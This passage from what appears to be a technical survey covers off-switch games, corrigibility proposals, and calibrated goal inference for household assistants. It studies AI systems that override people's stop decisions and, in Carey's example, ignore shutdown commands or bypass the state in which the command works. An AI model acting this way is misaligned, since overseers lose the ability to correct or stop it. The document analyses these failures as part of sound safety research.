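If making tea beats stopping, deferring is therefore the best option exactly when e is below 1 − p, the chance the assistant assigns to being wrong. If the person errs 20% of the time, the assistant defers with the exact posterior, where 1 − p is 0.4, but overrides the person with the network's posterior, where 1 − p is 0.1. An error rate of 0.2 has the same effect here as a cost of 0.2, so the average loss is again 0.20.

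The assistant can also treat a stop as evidence that the tea is unwanted. This person stops unwanted tea 80% of the time and wanted tea 20% of the time, so a stop multiplies the odds that the tea is unwanted by four. A stop would lower the exact posterior probability that the person wants tea from 0.60 to 0.27, and the assistant would agree that it should stop. It would lower the network's probability only from 0.90 to 0.69, and making tea would still look better, so the assistant would have no reason to offer the person a chance to stop it.

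Overriding the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The car's confidence is justified, but an overconfident network would lead to the same decision when it isn't. An underconfident network can make the assistant defer when it should act. In the earlier example of the person holding the tin, the exact posterior gives tea a probability of 0.95 but the network's gives it 0.70, so the assistant defers and gets 0.75 instead of 0.90. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that overconfident agents will be hard to correct and underconfident ones will be ineffective.

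They also studied a person who follows the Boltzmann formula, which means making fewer mistakes when more is at stake. When β is 1 and the value at stake is 1, this person errs 27% of the time, again between the network's 0.1 and the exact 0.4.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about the shape of the posterior and the pattern of mistakes. They showed that the choice depends on only five quantities: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case. Acting beats deferring exactly when

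P(good) × P(stop if good) × average benefit > P(bad) × P(stop if bad) × average harm

This condition follows from the proof of the main theorem; the corollary printed in the paper omits a term and could never hold. With payoffs of 1 and −1 and the same error rate in both cases, the condition reduces to e > 1 − p.

The left side contains only mistaken stops, so only those errors give the assistant a reason to override the person. If a polite visitor never stops tea they want but lets 40% of unwanted tea through, deferring is worth 0.86 and making tea is worth 0.80 even under the network's posterior, so the assistant still defers. If an impatient visitor stops all unwanted tea but also 20% of wanted tea, an assistant using the network's posterior overrides them, while one using the exact posterior does not.

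### Learning the uncertainty from choices

Both of these analyses take the assistant's uncertainty as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) has the assistant learn it from the person's choices. The person first sends a message containing some of these choices, such as which of two risotto recipes with different amounts of butter they prefer. The assistant fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible utility functions, to the choices. It then decides whether to carry out a new plan, keep things as they are, or defer. The person judges each option's value with some random error, both in the message and when the assistant defers.

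Benavoli and colleagues proved that deferring is always optimal if the assistant is uncertain and the person makes no errors, and never optimal if the assistant is certain and the person makes errors. If the assistant is uncertain and the person makes errors, the answer depends on the posterior's means, variances and correlations. When sending a message carries a penalty, an assistant that is certain never defers, even to someone who is always right.

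Their formula extends the bell-curve example to a person who makes errors. Let U be the plan's advantage over the status quo, and suppose the person judges each option with an error whose standard deviation is 0.25. Deferring is worth 0.068 more than acting under the exact posterior, but it appears to be worth 0.008 less under the network's narrower one. The assistant therefore wrongly acts, even though the network gets the plan's average value exactly right.

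### Uncertainty that leaves out the real mistake

An assistant that defers only because it is uncertain may stop deferring when its model of the person is wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a simulated robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The robot uses the orders so far to infer how much the person values various features of the outcome. If its model is right and the person makes mistakes, a robot that acts on its posterior mean for those values does better than one that always obeys. It becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best.

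This advantage can turn into a loss if the robot's model leaves out a feature that the person cares about. Milli and colleagues found that such a robot was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. In the kitchen, someone may stop the tea because it is late and they want to avoid caffeine. If the robot's model includes taste but not caffeine, the robot can explain the stop only as a slip or as a dislike of tea, and strong evidence that the person likes tea makes a slip seem more likely.

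The robots in these experiments used the maximum-likelihood estimate, the single set of values that best explains the orders, with no posterior. A robot using this estimate is at least as obedient to the first order as one using any other estimate of the person's values. This is compatible with Benavoli and colleagues' result that assistants without uncertainty never defer, because their assistant has to decide whether to let the person speak. Milli and colleagues' robot hears the order before it fits its estimate, so the estimate moves to agree with the order.

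*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases where an assistant ignores shutdown commands even though it is uncertain about what the person values. In one game, a plan is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error flips the sign of the θ term, so that the system values the plan at 2 + 52θ. The faulty system doesn't know θ, but it values the plan above the alternative in both cases, so no order changes its choice. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the system then ignores a shutdown command and causes a loss of 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

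Carey adds that a mistaken prior could cause the same problem, but doesn't work out an example. In the kitchen, suppose the designer assumes that 90% of visitors want tea and 5% want each of the other two goals, when in fact all three are equally common. After the walk, the exact posterior under that prior gives tea a probability of 0.96. The assistant would override even a person who errs only 5% of the time, although tea is wrong for 40% of the people who make this walk. Because the posterior is exact, the error comes from misspecification rather than an inference gap.

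### Three ways to make deference more robust

Researchers have proposed using richer models of the person, keeping the system more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and requiring it to accept correction regardless of its posterior.

A richer model can recognize that people sometimes act in order to be understood. In an example by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot each have one block left to place. One target shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A person who wants the first shape has to place their block at the side, but someone who wants the second could start with either position. If the robot's prior for the first shape is b, and it assumes that the person acts without considering the robot, its posterior after seeing a block placed at the side is at most

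2b ÷ (1 + b)

When b is below 1/3, this stays below 1/2, and the robot finishes the wrong shape whatever the person does. The limit applies even to exact inference. But a robot that reads the move as a signal infers that a person who wanted the other shape would have placed the block on top, so it can become nearly certain of the right shape from any prior that doesn't rule that shape out.

The guarantee holds only in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't make the task harder. It also assumes nearly perfect rationality. Someone who places a block without thinking about the robot could convince it of a goal they don't have. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge this concern about modelling errors, but argue that such a robot still gives people more control because it responds more to what they do.

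A floor on uncertainty is simpler. Suppose the kitchen assistant never estimates its chance of being wrong at less than 0.25. If people err 20% of the time, it always defers, which corrects the network's mistake and gains 0.20 on the ambiguous walk. But it also defers to people who are already holding the tea tin, and loses 0.15 each time. With nine such people for every ambiguous one, as before, it loses 1.35 for every 0.20 it gains.

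Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar loss in simulations where the assistant received a noisy observation of U. The assistant produced the most value when the variance of its belief matched that of the true posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A floor on uncertainty doesn't solve Carey's problem either, because the faulty system can be as uncertain as possible about θ and still prefer the plan.

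The remaining approach requires the agent to defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer. In the one-step game, the agent therefore always waits for the person, whatever its posterior and however often the person makes mistakes.

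This protects against the network's overconfidence but gives up the benefit of justified confidence. The kitchen assistant would wait for permission even when the person was holding the tin. Nayebi also proves that an agent can accept every correction and still do harm on average. Nayebi rules this out by assuming that the person always stops a plan that looks worse than shutting down, and that shutting down isn't harmful on average. If the agent has to learn the five objectives, the guarantee weakens to a limit on the probability of failure, and that limit grows with the learning error.

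A narrower duty to defer covers only explicit commands. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives a shutdown command strict priority over any amount of success at the task. A large fixed bonus for obeying wouldn't be enough, because the value of completing many tasks could exceed it. They recommend building this priority in, since learning it from people's choices would require many examples with and without the command. Strict priority suits a clear instruction such as "shut down" better than a vague one such as "do no harm", because almost any action has some chance of causing harm.

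Even with this duty, the assistant in Benavoli and colleagues' model uses the posterior to decide when to pause before acting. The kitchen assistant would obey a command to stop, but with the network's posterior it might drop the teabag into the mug before anyone could tell it to stop.

An assistant may also try to avoid commands that it would have to obey. Carey found that hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command made the average outcome positive again, at 0.9. But when the faulty system could bypass the only state in which the command worked, it did, and the average became negative. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed a safety layer that gives the agent a reason to protect the layer's key parts, although a sufficiently hostile environment can still break it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Thornley's proposal for agents that have no preference between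 shorter and longer futures. Such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its goal to accept shutdown.

### What has been tested

No published experiment seems to have tested deference with an amortized posterior. The closest is a simulation in Benavoli and colleagues' signalling-game paper. They generated 1,000 utility functions and gave the assistant 30 noisy choices from each. The assistant then chose between acting, doing nothing and deferring, using one of four methods: a single best estimate, either of two Gaussian approximations of the posterior, or samples from the posterior without a Gaussian approximation.

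It never deferred with the single estimate. The other three methods led to fairly similar decisions, and sampling came closest to optimal. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that being approximately Bayesian is better than ignoring uncertainty.

That is encouraging for approximate posteriors in general, but the simulation fitted each one to a single person's choices, so none had an amortization gap. The assistant also knew the correct prior and how noisy the choices were. The published comparison shows how often each method led to each decision, but not how much value the wrong decisions lost.

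Qiu and colleagues' flight task would suit a direct test because its exact posterior is known. An experimenter could let simulated users with a known error rate veto a booking, and apply the same deferral rule to the exact posterior and to a trained network's posterior. The difference in the users' average reward would measure the loss from the network's errors.

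## Can it tell when to act cautiously?

An assistant can get the missing information from the person by asking, as with REVOIR, or by deferring, as in the off-switch game. Sometimes it can do neither, for example when the person in the kitchen is on the phone with their back turned. The assistant then has to commit to a guess, hedge by doing something that serves several goals, or wait.

### The probability needed to commit

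Let the right help be worth 1, as before, and let the wrong help cost L. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant gives its best guess a probability of p, then

value of committing = p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

When L is 1, the assistant should make a drink only if the probability that it's the right one is above 0.50. Suppose L rises to 3 because making the wrong drink would use up the last clean mug and the last of the milk. The threshold then rises to 0.75. The exact posterior gives tea a probability of 0.60, so the assistant should wait. But the network gives tea 0.90, so the assistant makes it, expecting a payoff of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Its actual average payoff is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

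The assistant would commit at any L below 9 using the network's posterior, but only below 1.5 using the exact one. Between those values, the expected loss from the network's error is 0.4L − 0.6, which approaches 3.0 as L approaches 9. Above 9, the assistant would wait under either posterior, so the error is harmless. Overconfidence therefore does the most damage when the stakes are high but just below the level at which the assistant would wait.

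The assistant can hedge by fetching a cup, which is worth 0.4 if the person wants tea or coffee and nothing if they want soup. It may also be able to keep watching until the goal is obvious and then help, which is worth 0.5 because the person has already done half the work by then.

| Option, with L at 3 | Value under the exact posterior | Value under the network's posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Make tea | −0.60 | 0.60 |
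| Fetch a cup | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Watch, then help late | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If late help isn't possible, the cup is the best choice under the exact posterior, but tea is the best choice under the network's posterior. Choosing tea loses 0.96 compared with choosing the cup. If late help is possible, watching is the best choice under the exact posterior, but tea is still the best choice under the network's.

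The network values the cup almost correctly, because its main error is to move probability from coffee to tea, and a cup is useful for both. But this error makes it overvalue the alternative, making tea. With the cup available, the assistant should make tea only if the probability of tea is above about 0.85, and the network's estimate of 0.90 is above that threshold too.

### Hedging in a simulated home

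Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, built a household helper that makes this kind of comparison at every step. A neural network proposes 20 goals, such as setting the kitchen table for three. A planner predicts what the person would do next under each goal, and NOPA discards the goals whose predictions don't match what the person does. The probability P that a subgoal is needed is the share of surviving proposals that include it. Its value is

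P × (steps the person would need − steps the helper needs) − steps the helper needs − 5 × disorder added

The first difference counts as zero if the helper would be slower. Suppose the person would need 30 steps to put a plate on the table, the helper would need 10, and moving the plate adds one unit of disorder. The value is then 20P − 15, so the helper should act when P is above 0.75.

The same formula produces hedges because the subgoals include intermediate steps. In one example, the helper could tell that the person needed two more plates but not which table they were for. It handed the plates to the person because that step was useful for either table. The helper could also put back objects that turned out to be unnecessary. Without this ability, it caused 11.2% more needless changes to the home.

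NOPA sped up the tasks more than a helper that planned for the network's single most probable goal. The advantage was larger with a less accurate network trained on 300 examples instead of 6,000, so planning for several goals partly made up for the network's lower accuracy. In 40 trials with 10 people, the three helpers tested ranked in the same order as they had with a simulated person.

NOPA's probabilities are still crude because it either keeps or discards each proposal and counts all the kept ones equally. If it keeps only one of the 20, every subgoal in that proposal gets a probability of 1, even though the person may have a goal that the network never proposed.

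### A language model rewarded for keeping several goals in mind

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models to do the inference in a single pass and used NOPA's planner to choose the help. In the household tasks, the model reads a description of the home and the person's actions so far, and writes ten possible goals with a probability q for each. Nobody tells it the true goal. Reinforcement learning instead rewards it with

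sum over listed goals of q × log(likelihood × prior) + entropy of the q's

A much larger language model estimates the likelihood and the prior. The prior rules out goals such as putting an apple in the dishwasher.

This reward is the ELBO, so it is highest for the exact posterior. The entropy term keeps the reward from favoring overconfidence. Without it, the best answer in the kitchen example would be to give tea a probability of 1, which scores −1.609, while the exact posterior scores only −2.00.

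The reward has two weaknesses as a source of calibrated probabilities. The q's must add up to one over the listed goals, so any unlisted goal gets a probability of zero, and Puig and colleagues' benchmark defines 661 possible goals. The formula also assumes that the listed goals are all different, so a model would gain entropy just by listing tea twice and splitting the probability between the two entries.

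Zhang and colleagues tested the models in 16 household episodes, with three runs of each. They measured speedup, which is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus one.

| Model inferring the goals | Speedup |
|---|---|
| MindZero, trained from Qwen3-4B | 19.1% |
| The same, without the prior | 17.0% |
| The same, with a single hypothesis | 10.3% |
| The same, without the entropy term | 5.2% |
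| Qwen3-4B before training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% |

With a speedup of 19.1%, the tasks took 84% as long as they did without help. In a separate grid world, MindZero reached speedups of 23.0% and 24.5% with two other small models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup, because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up.

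Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop without the entropy term to the model becoming overconfident and settling on one goal too early. In their conference slides, they list the entropy term, the prior and the use of several hypotheses as three things that keep the hypotheses diverse. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. In theory, a model trained without the entropy term should put all its probability on the most probable goal, as the single-hypothesis model does, so the two should help equally well. But one reached 5.2% and the other 10.3%, so something else must differ, such as how well the training worked. A cleaner test would keep the trained model's list of goals and only sharpen its probabilities.

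The benefit carried over to real people. When twelve students controlled the main character in four household tasks, MindZero gave an average speedup of 19.7% (standard error 6.3 percentage points). Gemini 3 Flash gave 23.4%, a difference that could be chance, and the untrained Qwen3-4B gave 2.6%. It slowed people down in two of the four tasks, by as much as 18.5%, while MindZero helped in all four. The published results for each task show that the standard error reflects variation between the tasks, not between the people. With only four tasks, a 95% interval for MindZero's average runs from about zero to 40%.

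Speedup doesn't measure calibration, and Zhang and colleagues report no calibration error. Many posteriors lead the planner to the same action, and so to the same speedup. In the plate example without the disorder penalty, the helper acts whenever P is above 0.50, so it does the same thing whether the network outputs 0.60 or 0.90. Speedup also measures only time. Bringing the wrong plate may add a few steps to the person's task or none, which corresponds to a small L, and overconfidence does little harm when L is small.

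### When the person has to undo the help

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, counted the work that a robot's mistaken help creates. They simulated several weeks in three households, using a language model to play a person who could accept the robot's action, undo it, or move the object to where it was needed. Earlier evaluations had replayed fixed records of people living without a robot, so a wrong action never changed what happened next.

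An earlier method, SLaTe-PRO, scored 0.634 out of 1 on the fixed records but 0.216 with the responsive person. It acts only when its confidence is above a threshold, yet it saved the person 2.1% of their actions and disturbed another 18.1%. A language model prompted to predict the person's next moves added a net 174.5% to the person's work. Patel and Chernova's method, GAP, saved 17.7%, while a robot with perfect foresight could save 44.4%. GAP infers goals as well as actions, and learns from the placements that the person undoes.

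These failures show that a threshold offers little protection if the probabilities were calibrated in a different situation. A network may be calibrated on people who live alone, but its mistakes then change the home, and the behaviour it observes no longer resembles its training data. The failures don't measure an inference gap, because some of these methods don't output a posterior over goals.

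GAP was right 53% of the time when it prepared for a goal the person hadn't started on, and 62% of the time when it helped with the current goal. If undoing a mistake takes one action and correct help saves one, L is 1 and both figures are above the threshold of 0.50. If L were 3, both kinds of help would do more harm than good on average. Patel and Chernova weight all actions equally and leave a fuller weighting to future work.

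### Planning for bad cases

Some mistakes cost far more than a few extra steps, and the assistant may not know which ones. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider a designer who writes a reward function for a robot while thinking only of grass and dirt, and then sends the robot somewhere with lava. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants:

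P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

The training maps have no lava, so every possible reward for lava leads to the same behaviour there. The posterior for that reward therefore stays as wide as the prior.

Ramachandran and Amir showed that the plan with the highest expected reward depends only on the posterior mean, so a wide posterior doesn't by itself make the robot careful. If the mean reward for lava is zero, the robot walks through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a set of reward functions from the posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the set. This usually kept the robot out of the lava, even when its sensors had no specific signal for lava.

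"Worst" needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a reward function changes its worst case but not what the person wants. If the starting state counts as zero under every sampled reward, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would also avoid good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold.

The degree of caution also depends on which rewards happen to be in the sample. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) fix the level of caution by using the 95% value at risk, a measure from finance. It is the loss that a plan stays at or below with a probability of 0.95. For each sampled reward function, they compute the plan's loss, which is how much worse it does than the best possible plan, and sort these losses. With 100 samples, they take the second-largest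 loss, which leaves a margin for sampling error.

In one example, a single demonstration showed that red squares were worse than white ones but not by how much. The plan that was best for the most likely reward treated red as only slightly worse, while the plan with the lowest value at risk avoided red. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) used value at risk as a stopping rule. A robot learning to set a table requests demonstrations until its value at risk falls below a chosen limit. If its posterior were overconfident, the robot would stop asking too early.

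Risk aversion can correct some overconfidence. In the kitchen example, if the person wants something other than tea, making tea loses 4 compared with the right help. The network assigns this a probability of 0.10. Because that is above 0.05, the 95% value at risk is 4, the same as under the exact posterior. If the network had given tea a probability of 0.96, the value at risk would have been zero.

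Conditional value at risk changes less abruptly, because it averages over the worst 5% of cases. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) combines it with the ordinary average, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous actions:

λ × average performance + (1 − λ) × average over the worst cases

When λ is 0.9, the kitchen network's posterior gives 0.24 for making tea and 0.38 for fetching a cup, so the assistant correctly fetches the cup. But when λ is 0.8, it would also fetch only a cup for someone who is holding the tea tin and has a 0.95 probability of wanting tea.

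### The tails are the least tested part

All these methods rely on the tails of the posterior, which hold the small probabilities of very bad outcomes. A posterior that is too narrow is most inaccurate there. In the earlier example, the exact posterior for a plan's value had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the network halved the standard deviation.

| Chance of a worse outcome, according to the network | Actual chance |
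|---|---|
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 6% |

A network can also pass the usual tests and miss a rare but very bad outcome. Suppose the value of tea averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, for 98% of people, but is about −10 for the 2% who react badly to caffeine. ELBO training with a single bell curve would fit the large group and leave out the small one. KL(network, exact) would be only 0.02 nats, less than a tenth of the kitchen network's. The 90% interval would contain the true value for 88% of people, which is close to the target. But the network would put the worst 1% of outcomes below −0.16, when they are actually around −10. The bell curves that Baur and colleagues use can't represent a small second group either.

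Most of the coverage tests described earlier stop at 95% or below, so they are weak evidence about events with a probability of 1%. The risk-averse methods mostly used slow sampling, and even that doesn't guarantee accurate tails. Brown and Niekum tested their bound on a demonstrator who acted at random a fifth of the time. The bound was highly accurate with β at moderate values of up to 10. With β at 50, the model treated the random moves as deliberate choices, and the bound often fell below the true loss. That error comes from misspecification, and an amortized posterior would add its own error.

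In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), Brown, Coleman and colleagues made sampling fast enough for Atari games, drawing 100,000 reward functions in five minutes on a laptop. They trained a network to extract features from the screen, froze it, and sampled only the weights that turn those features into a reward. The samples therefore reflect uncertainty about the weights but not about the features, so a danger that the features don't capture won't appear in the tails of the sampled distribution.

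### What designers propose

An, Xuan and colleagues (October 2026), in *Vision*, argue that a home assistant should take into account why it is uncertain. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. The proposed assistant can act, suggest, ask, keep watching, choose a reversible action or stay silent. If months of observation show that someone's choices vary, it might take a likely action that is easy to undo, but if its prediction comes mainly from other people's habits, it should try to learn more first.

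The reason for the uncertainty makes no difference to a single decision with no chance to learn. Tea at 0.60 is worth −0.6 when L is 3, whether the person is a stranger or someone who has tea on 60% of days. When the assistant can still learn, the reason affects what is worth learning. More observation would reveal a stranger's habits but wouldn't make a variable person predictable. An and colleagues suggest that the assistant should eventually stop trying to find a fixed preference in such a person. But even someone whose choices vary usually knows what they want today, so asking them can still be useful when they are free to answer.

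The preference for reversible actions is more robust because it doesn't require the assistant to know why it is uncertain. If undoing a mistake carries a penalty of only 0.2, the probability needed to commit falls from 0.75 to 0.17, so the assistant would commit with either the exact probability of 0.60 or the network's estimate of 0.90.

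## Can the gap be narrowed without losing the speed?

An action that is easy to undo isn't always available, so a more accurate posterior is also useful. A slow sampler would provide one, but the assistant in the kitchen has only a second or two. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that either add a little computation for each new person or put all the extra work into training.

### Refining each answer

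A designer can treat the network's output as a starting point. The program takes the centre and width that the network gives for one person, and adjusts them in a few steps that raise the ELBO for that person alone:

new setting = old setting + step size × gradient of the ELBO

The steps move the network's estimate towards the best distribution in the family for this case, so they reduce the amortization gap directly. In the earlier sugar example, the exact posterior had a standard deviation of 1 and the network gave 0.5. Three steps of size 0.5 on the logarithm of the network's standard deviation raise the standard deviation to 0.73, 0.92 and 0.99. The coverage of the 90% interval rises from 59% to 77%, 87% and 90%.

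Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019), in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, build on several such hybrids. Ordinary refinement produces a series of distributions and discards all but the last. Their method draws a sample from every distribution and weights it by its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability density it was drawn with. The logarithm of the average weight is a lower bound on log p(x), and with the right averaging it is at least as tight as the bound from the last step alone.

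The program can also use the weights to define a new posterior, by picking one of the samples with probability proportional to its weight. For a variant that draws a second, independent sample at each step, Shu, Bui and colleagues prove that this posterior is at least as close to the exact one as the last refined distribution is. It doesn't have to be a bell curve, so it can also reduce the approximation gap. In their experiments, variational autoencoders trained this way consistently did better than those trained with ordinary refinement. These results are evidence about how well the decoder learned, but the experiments didn't test calibration.

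Each refinement step has to evaluate the likelihood and its gradient. In reward inference, that means planning again for a slightly different reward function, so three steps are fast only if planning is fast. Refinement is unnecessary for a short list of goals, such as tea, coffee and soup, because the assistant can multiply the prior by the likelihood for each goal and divide each product by their sum to get the exact posterior.

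Refinement can also do harm because it optimizes the ELBO. In the example where someone either loves or hates sugar, refining the wide curve from cross-entropy training would pull it onto one peak. An assistant that had been unsure would become confident and be wrong half the time.

### Reweighting with the explicit model

The assistant can instead draw candidate goals from the network and correct their probabilities with the model of behaviour. Each candidate gets the weight

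weight = prior × likelihood ÷ network's probability

In the kitchen example, the rescaled weights are 0.67 for tea, 3.75 for coffee and 5 for soup. Multiplying the network's output of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) by these weights gives the exact posterior, (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The assistant needs to plan only for the goals the network proposes, which saves a lot of time when there are hundreds of possible goals.

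But reweighting cannot add a goal that the network never proposed. Ten samples from the kitchen network miss soup 82% of the time and coffee 43% of the time. In 35% of cases all ten are tea, and the corrected posterior then gives tea a probability of 1, which is worse than the original 0.90. A 95% chance of including soup would require 149 samples.

Drawing some candidates from the prior is a safeguard that takes little compute. With five samples from the network and five from the prior, the chance of missing soup falls to 12%. Patel and colleagues used a similar mixture to estimate the size of a region by weighted sampling. The true size was about 1.3. Samples from an overconfident network alone gave an estimate of 50.7, and mixing in samples from the prior brought it down to 1.4.

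Jha, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested reweighting on a problem where exact inference is possible but slow. In a simulated grid with ten coloured blocks, Alice wants to put two particular blocks together, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her. Neither knows the other's goal. An observer trying to infer Bob's goal has to work out what Bob thinks Alice wants. Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has two, so there are 90 hypotheses, each of which requires planning.

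In this method, a network proposes goals for Alice, and a planner then computes the weights. With only six of the 90 hypotheses, the method inferred Bob's goal about as accurately as exact inference. Random proposals and a version of ToMnet trained to name Bob's goal directly were both much less accurate. The network's top guess about Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time, compared with 2% for chance, so a network that is usually wrong can still be enough when a planner checks its proposals.

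Accuracy levelled off at six hypotheses, but the uncertainty estimates kept improving, as measured by KL divergence from exact inference, because a larger sample is more likely to include other goals that explain the same behaviour. An assistant needs those other goals to decide whether to ask a question, so it should sample more hypotheses than accuracy alone requires.

Jha and colleagues found much the same in a driving simulation in which all the drivers were simulated. Considering only nine of 72 hypotheses predicted a car's next action about as well as exact inference did. The networks were trained on three attentive drivers, but the method still beat the alternatives with four cars, or when one of the three drivers ignored the others. With the inattentive driver, considering a quarter of the hypotheses brought the posterior closer to exact inference but made the predictions slightly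 less accurate.

### Learning the planner instead of the posterior

Since planning takes up nearly all the time in exact inference, a designer can train a network to replace the planner and leave Bayes' rule as it is.

Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, did this for simple movements such as throwing a bean bag at a target. They model a person with a noisy view of the distance, a prior belief about likely distances, an unsteady arm and a cost for missing. The person picks the throw with the lowest expected cost. For most cost functions, no known formula gives the best throw, so a researcher inferring the person's beliefs and costs has to compute it again for every candidate set of values.

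Their network takes a set of values and a perceived distance, and outputs the best throw. It trains without solved examples by minimizing the average penalty for the throws it chooses. The researcher then puts the network inside the likelihood and runs an ordinary sampler. Training took 10 minutes, and drawing 20,000 posterior samples for a person with 60 throws then took 10 seconds.

For a quadratic cost, the best throw has a formula, so Straub and colleagues could run the same sampler with and without the network. The contours of the two posteriors matched closely. Over 100 simulated people, the posterior means were equally close to the true values.

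The network matched the formula even when the data were ambiguous. Someone who keeps throwing short may expect near targets or may dislike effort. The posterior should then be a long ridge that allows for either explanation, and both methods produced one. Testing people at two levels of visual noise largely resolved the ambiguity, but the same number of throws at one level did not.

In the kitchen example, such a network would take a goal and a position and output the value of each step. Three passes, one for each goal, would give the three likelihoods, and Bayes' rule would combine them with the prior to give the posterior. There would be no approximation gap and no encoder to overfit, and the designer could change the prior without retraining.

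Errors in the learned values would remain, but they would have little effect at first. If the network overestimated the value of the walk for a tea drinker by 0.2, the probability of tea would rise only from 0.60 to 0.62. But if it made the same error at each of ten similar steps, the odds of tea would roughly double.

Straub and colleagues' network makes a single decision, but choosing a route through a kitchen takes a longer plan. For continuous rewards, a sampler that runs for 10 seconds is also too slow for an assistant that has to respond in one or two. The approach works best with a list of goals. It would also speed up reweighting, since the assistant could check a hundred proposed goals with one quick pass each.

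Refining, reweighting and learning the planner all bring the output closer to the exact posterior of the assumed model, but none of them corrects a wrong model of the person. If the designer sets β to 2 for someone whose β is 1, a perfect correction lowers the estimated probability that the person wants tea from 0.90 to 0.81, although only 60% of these people want it. Correction may even increase the error. In Elsemüller and colleagues' tests, some networks handled unexpected noise better than exact inference did, and correcting them towards the exact posterior would have removed that advantage.

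### Training for coverage

Another approach gives up on matching the exact posterior for each person and aims for stated probabilities that are right on average. Falkiewicz and colleagues add a coverage test to the training penalty. For each simulated person, the program computes α, the share of the network's posterior that lies on values less probable than the true one. If the posteriors are calibrated, α is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the sugar example, where the network's standard deviation is half what it should be, α is below 0.1 in 41% of cases instead of 10%. The program sorts the N values of α in a batch and adds

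λ × average of (rank ÷ N − α)²

to the usual cross-entropy. The parameter λ sets how much coverage counts. A one-sided version penalizes only overconfidence.

Falkiewicz and colleagues tested the one-sided version on six of the problems used by Hermans and colleagues, with eight training sizes for each problem. It removed the overconfidence in nearly all cases. One exception was inferring the masses of colliding black holes, where neural posterior estimation stayed overconfident at every training size. Falkiewicz and colleagues suggest a larger λ for such cases. The average log score was usually close to that of ordinary training and sometimes better, perhaps because the extra term reduces overfitting. The two-sided version, which aims for exact calibration, worked on only some of the problems.

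Training took about twice as long on a graphics processor, but the finished network runs as fast as before. The drawback is that λ makes the network's posteriors more cautious but less informative, and Patel and colleagues point out that nobody can know its best setting without the exact posterior.

Delaunoy's thesis develops a related penalty called balancing. The thesis first applies it to neural ratio estimation, which trains a classifier to distinguish matching pairs of parameters and data from shuffled ones. The penalty pushes the classifier's average outputs on the two kinds of pair to add up to one, as they would for a perfect classifier. Networks trained this way were often close to calibrated, and otherwise tended to be underconfident. In the kitchen, underconfidence would mean more needless questions.

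These penalties require enough simulated cases to estimate coverage. When there are few, many different sets of network weights fit the data equally well but disagree about new cases. Hermans and colleagues found that averaging several separately trained networks helps. Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a probability distribution over the weights. They choose the starting distribution so that the average output before training is close to the prior over the unknown quantity, which is calibrated by definition. Training then moves the output away from the prior only as far as the data support.

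The resulting posteriors were not overconfident even with about ten simulations, but they were wide, and the method needed more simulations than an ordinary network to become equally informative. Reducing the influence of the starting distribution to a hundredth made the network learn faster but sometimes made it overconfident again. With that setting, a few hundred simulations of the distribution of galaxies were enough for informative and well-calibrated estimates. For the same problem, 44,100 simulations had taken over 35 million hours of processor time.

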